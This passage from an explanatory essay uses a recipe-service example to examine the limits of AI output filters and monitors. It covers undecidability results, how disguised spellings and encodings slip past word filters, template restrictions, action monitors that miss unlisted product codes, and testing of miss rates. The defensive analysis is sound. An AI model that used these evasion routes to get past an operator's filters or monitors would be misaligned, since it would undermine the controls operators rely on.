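The operator wants to block *R*, the set of strings that the protected model reads as a blocked word. If the model, the length of messages and the running time are all fixed, even *R* is decidable. A filter can run the test from the first section, asking the model ten times which ingredient the customer means, with the random choices fixed in advance. This takes about ten times as much computing power as running the model once. The difference in computing power matters because a filter that uses less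 has to predict the result without running the test.

An operator can write simple rules for hyphens, Base64 and reversed text, but no list of rules covers every rewriting that a customer could describe to a model that follows instructions and runs code. The impossibility results concern this open-ended set of encodings and are not a reason to omit rules for known alterations such as hyphens.

### How often a filter fails

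A proof that some inputs escape a filter doesn't show how often real inputs escape it. For any length an operator chooses, there is a filter that makes no mistakes on texts up to that length. Its mistakes, though infinite in number, could all be on messages longer than anyone will type.

The halting problem, the question of whether a program stops, is an extreme example. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, studied simple machines that read and write on a tape with a left end. They proved that almost all programs for these machines run off the end of the tape before repeating an internal state. A checker can detect this by running each program for at most as many steps as it has states. As the number of states grows, the share of programs the checker can settle approaches 100%, although no checker can settle them all.

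This result depends on the type of machine. For machines whose tape has no ends, the two researchers could guarantee an answer for only about 13.5% of programs, those with no instruction to stop. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) shows that the share of unsolved cases also depends on the programming language. In some languages, every checker leaves at least a fixed share of programs unsolved once the programs are long enough.

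Valmari also shows that no program is hard for every checker, because a developer can build the correct answer for that program into a new checker. The new checker still has infinitely many hard cases. Similarly, an operator can keep adding missed spellings to a word list, but the filter will still miss others.

Amer and colleagues prove that a filter's average error can be tiny even when the policy is undecidable. Suppose the operator knows how often each reply occurs and wants to wrongly block less than 0.1% of them. Some finite set of replies makes up more than 99.9% of the traffic. A filter that passes only the permitted replies in this set lets no forbidden reply through. With a million replies a day, it would wrongly block fewer than 1,000 on average. But someone has to label every reply in the set correctly, and for an undecidable policy no single program can label every possible set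 correctly.

A low average doesn't protect the service from people who search for the exceptions. If adversaries account for a share *α* of uses, get a forbidden reply past the filter with probability *σ*, and cause a loss of at least *λ* each time they succeed, then

expected loss per use ≥ *ασλ*

With *α* = 0.001, *σ* = 0.2 and *λ* = £5, a million uses would cost at least £1,000 on average, however well the filter handles ordinary traffic.

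### Restricting what customers can send

An operator can avoid unexpected encodings by accepting only requests that staff have checked in advance. Glukhov and colleagues describe templates, fixed sentences with slots, such as "Find a recipe for [dish] with [ingredient]". A classifier chooses the template that best fits what the customer wrote.

If the slots accept only 40 listed dishes and 100 listed ingredients, there are 4,000 possible requests, few enough for staff to check. "P-i-n-e-a-p-p-l-e" isn't on the ingredient list, so the service can't pass it on, even if no filter recognises the word. The operator could also store the 4,000 answers in a table and do without the language model.

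Limiting users to a fixed list of requests removes most of what makes a language model useful. A customer could no longer ask why a sauce has curdled, for example. Slots that accept free text would make the service more flexible, but they would also let altered words back in. Glukhov and colleagues point out that people can sometimes combine several permitted answers into a forbidden one, so checking each request separately may not be enough. Checking just the pairs among the 4,000 requests would mean checking almost 8 million combinations.

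### Limiting what the model can do

Suppose the recipe service can also order groceries. A program called a monitor can compare the product code in each order with a list of codes for ham and stop any order that matches. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor makes no mistakes if it can observe every action, can stop each one in time and has a complete list of forbidden actions. The monitor checks only the code, so it doesn't matter how the customer spelled "ham".

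The guarantee covers only what is on the list. A breakfast box that contains ham has its own product code, so the monitor allows it unless the operator has listed that code too. The monitor also doesn't stop the model from writing about ham. If the forbidden action is sending a certain kind of text, the monitor has to classify the text and has the same difficulty as any other filter.

Glukhov and colleagues suggest a general form of the rule mentioned earlier that a model should have no more privileges than the source of the text it reads. Every user, model and tool gets a security level, and a tool carries out only instructions from sources at its own level or above. A service that follows this rule can't automatically buy the ingredients for a recipe it finds on a stranger's website, even though some customers would want it to.

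### Accepting a measured error rate

An operator who wants open-ended conversation must give up the guarantee and accept some mistakes. Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy state the acceptable error rate, the kind of use and adversary it applies to, and who reviews the mistakes.

For example, the operator could test 3,000 randomly chosen messages with disguised words. A filter that misses 0.1% of such messages would have only about a 5% chance of catching all 3,000, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If the filter does catch them all, the operator can be fairly confident that its miss rate is below 0.1% for messages of that kind. This result doesn't apply to new disguises, and the operator should repeat the test after any change to the protected model.

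Blocking more text reduces misses but can also cause harm. Amer and colleagues warn that a filter may withhold information people need to recognise a danger. If the recipe service never mentions pineapple, it can't warn a customer with a pineapple allergy that a sauce contains it.
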